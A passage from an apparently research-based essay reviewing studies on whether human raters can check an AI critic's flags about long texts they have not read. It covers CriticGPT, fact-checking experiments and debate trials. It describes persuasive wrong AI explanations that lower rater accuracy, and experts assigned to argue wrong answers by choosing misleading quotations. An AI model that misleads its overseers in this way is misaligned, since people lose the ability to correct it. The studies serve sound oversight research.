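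All these figures for GPT-4o are pessimistic for ordinary summaries, whose true claims are easier to confirm than NoCha's.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A correct flag can still mislead if the explanation is wrong. Three members of the team behind NoCha checked explanations for 293 correct verdicts about seven books that they had read. Karpinska and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Wrong explanations for correct verdicts |
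|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.9% (13 of 77) |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% (15 of 69) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.3% (13 of 46) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.0% (27 of 60) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.9% (27 of 41) |

The samples are too small to separate Opus from GPT-4o, but Flash was clearly worse than either.

One example, from a model that the three didn't include in their count, concerns Nora Roberts's novel *Inheritance*. The false claim is that Sonya befriends Trey's sister Anna and Trey's cousin Owen, who becomes involved in solving the mystery of the lost brides. Owen is actually Sonya's cousin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the claim, but it accepted that Owen was Trey's cousin and wrongly objected that he doesn't try to solve the mystery. A rater who followed this explanation would delete the correct detail about the mystery and leave the error about whose cousin Owen is.

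Someone who hadn't read the book couldn't tell from the explanation that it was wrong, because it names the right characters, mentions real events and reaches the right verdict. If wrong explanations are as common for caught errors as for other correct verdicts, only about 6 of the GPT-4o critic's 28 flags would be both correct and correctly explained, and about 3 of Gemini 1.5 Flash's 51.

If a flag quotes a contradicting passage, the rater can look it up in an electronic copy. At two minutes a flag, the rater can check 15 of the 28 flags in half an hour, which would include about four of the real errors. But no single page can confirm that Ines never visits Rome, so checking that flag properly could take the roughly 12 hours a person needs to read a novel.

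### Raters who could check the critic

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labellers wrote as many criticisms of a short summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some also saw eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, but they might have accepted bad critiques. To test this, the researchers included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw.

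Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% with it. The writers of these summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms and 71% of the assisted ones to be valid. The model's help therefore increased the number of criticisms without making them noticeably worse. Criticisms of minor flaws and missing material increased most, while criticisms of inaccuracies, which matter most to a source-checking critic, increased only modestly.

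Even with the passage and a model's help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and 29% of their criticisms were invalid. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained to criticise code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed model-written code, typically spending about fifty minutes on each task. When assisted, they started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

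These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT working alone. The model invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did, and the teams fell in between. Contractors commonly deleted some of the model's comments but less often added their own. So people helped more by removing false alarms than by finding problems the model had missed.

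That is encouraging for human review of a critic's list, but the contractors could run the code and look up how a function worked. A rater who hasn't read the novel about Ines has no comparable way to dismiss a false alarm.

The same study used CriticGPT to look for problems in answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked such answers down that far only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the critic's benefit if the critic tends to flag worse answers, as it should. The contractors had also read the critique before judging, so persuasion may account for some of the 24%.

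### When people believe a wrong explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured persuasion more directly. They had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each, half true and half false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to verify. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16: one had no help, one saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, one saw a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), one saw both the paragraphs and ChatGPT's response, and one saw ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false.

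Accuracy was 59% with no help, 74% with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs. The explanation was also faster, at about one minute per claim against two and a half. But the average hides a large difference between claims that ChatGPT's single explanation got right and those it got wrong:

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
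| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT did worse than they would have by guessing. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so participants who read its explanations would have done slightly better, on average, by copying every verdict.

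Participants who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that matched it. A rater can notice such a contradiction without the source. Raters will catch fewer errors this way as models write more coherent explanations, and they would not have caught Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake about Owen.

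GPT-3.5 is an old model and the groups were small, but newer and larger studies have found a similar problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check single sentences from a chatbot's answers. They could search the web and were given different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

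Showing people quotations and search results raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than they did alone, so the fuller output brought no significant overall gain.

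In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence now made them less accurate overall. These raters had learned to find evidence on the web themselves. Raters can't learn the contents of an unread book through practice at checking claims, so quotations from a novel might stay useful for longer.

People sometimes rely on a wrong AI verdict even when the evidence is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI verdict and two documents they could open with a click. They could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research. They used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time.

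Written explanations made no clear difference to those rates, but they reduced the share of participants who opened all the evidence from 83% to 55–57%. Some people apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents. A novel takes far longer to search than two documents, so a rater would be more tempted to rely on the explanation.

The largest of these studies suggests that help from a model can weaken the corrections that make a human rater valuable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. They took the most common answer from each group of three people. One form of help gave raters up to three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question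 into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

| Help | Accuracy overall | When the model alone was wrong: without help | When the model alone was wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question split up by Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People working without help were right 62.5% of the time overall. The groups with help had about the same average accuracy because they did better on questions the models got right but were much worse at correcting the models' errors. Offering alternative answers did not prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but its list included the right answer, people who picked from the list chose that answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so other differences between the groups may explain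 some of the drop in error correction.

A rater who hasn't read the source is even less able to correct the model. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which people answered questions about stories they couldn't fully read. People who could talk to a model did better than either people or models alone. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from earlier work with optimistic results and concluded that those results were probably partly due to people knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and a rater checking claims about a recent novel may have almost none.

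### Judges who never see the story

The experiment closest to the case of an unread book is in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). People judged questions about science fiction stories without access to the text. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Experts who had the story argued for an assigned answer and could reveal short quotations, which the system marked as genuine.

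In a debate, two experts argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. The judges were always people, and the experts were either GPT-4 or people, mostly experienced student debaters.

| Format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| One human expert | 96 | 74% |
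| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| One GPT-4 expert | 76 | 80% |

A critic more closely resembles the single expert. When a human expert argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest expert. The quotations were genuine, but the expert had chosen which ones to show. A critic that selects passages badly poses the same danger, even without intent to deceive.

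Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong side, because its false arguments were unconvincing, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right side. Raters may therefore dismiss correct flags as well as believe wrong ones. Judges did no better with a debate between copies of GPT-4 than with a single copy, partly because the model often repeated quotations instead of finding new ones.

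The scores also showed that judges were overconfident. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the right one, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges with a single GPT-4 expert were right 80% of the time but averaged only −1.16. Extra rounds lowered their scores a little, and confident mistakes lowered them a lot, since putting 95% on the wrong answer scores about −4.3. Of the four formats, only debates between people had an average score better than −1, at −0.89.

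Newer work still hides the text from judges but uses stronger models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 30 human judges who could not read the stories and told them to trust only verified quotations. More persuasive debaters helped the judges reach the truth. Having two critics argue over each flag might help a rater in the same way, but the rater would have at least twice as much argument to read.

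One objection to these experiments is that the experts' only advantage is having more information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the point that future AI systems will probably also exceed people in reasoning and other abilities. This is a serious limit for research on supervising such systems, but it matters less here because the rater's main disadvantage is not having read the book that the critic has read.

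### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have given raters a critic for a book-length source they hadn't read. The stories that Michael and colleagues hid from judges averaged 6,300 tokens, about a twentieth of the length of the novel about Ines. Judges in the human debates saw only 3.5% of a story on average, which suggests that a person can sometimes judge a dispute from very little text. But each question offered two answers, one of which was always right, and the experts had read a short text carefully, so the experiment can't show how a rater would respond to a critic that had overlooked a chapter.

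The fact-checking studies are good evidence that people tend to believe a fluent wrong explanation. They are weaker evidence about how often a rater would believe one in a long list of flags, because participants judged one claim or question at a time. A rater who finds three false alarms in a row may stop believing the remaining flags, including the correct ones. The work on code and short summaries shows that people can improve on a critic's list, but only when they can check it.

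A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Readers of recent novels have already labelled thousands of claims in model-written summaries, and their labels could serve as the answer key. New raters who hadn't read the books could get half an hour to check claims against an electronic copy, and some could also see a critic's flags, the passages it quoted, or both. The test would measure how many real errors each group found and how many true claims it rejected.

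### Sending the rater to the right pages

An imperfect critic can still help if it directs the rater to the right pages. Checking one page for each of the 28 flags means reading less than a tenth of a 350-page novel. The rater uses the critic as a search tool but makes the final judgement.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a single model's advice as a proof for a person to check. The outcome's reliability depends on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

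Suppose that looking up the cited page exposes 80% of the false alarms and that the rater wrongly dismisses 10% of the real errors. The GPT-4o critic's list would shrink from 28 flags to about 11, and 63% of them would be right. The rater would misjudge about 7 of the 100 claims, compared with 23 if they relied on the unchecked list. That is also fewer than if they accepted the whole report.

The assumed 80% may be too optimistic. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges could click on a quotation in an argument to jump to the highlighted place in the text, but the arguments still didn't help them. The judges had only 90 or 120 seconds, which may have been too little time to read around a quotation. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that a second turn of debate didn't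 help either.

Jain and colleagues found more favourable results: quotations without a verdict helped people and didn't mislead them. This suggests showing the rater the claim and the passages first, and the critic's verdict only after the rater has judged the claim.

Looking up the pages a critic cites works best when the critic has misread one of them, because the rater can see the misreading, and works badly when the critic has overlooked a passage elsewhere. Suppose Alves marries Ines's cousin and buys the mill, but the critic misses the wedding and so rejects the claim that the mill stays in Ines's family. It would cite the page where Alves buys the mill, and that page would seem to prove the critic right.

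The flags also don't lead the rater to errors that the critic missed. Having the critic also cite a passage for every claim it accepts would partly fix this. If the cited passage doesn't support the claim, the critic may have missed an error. In the example, the rater would have to read about 72 more pages to find two or three errors.
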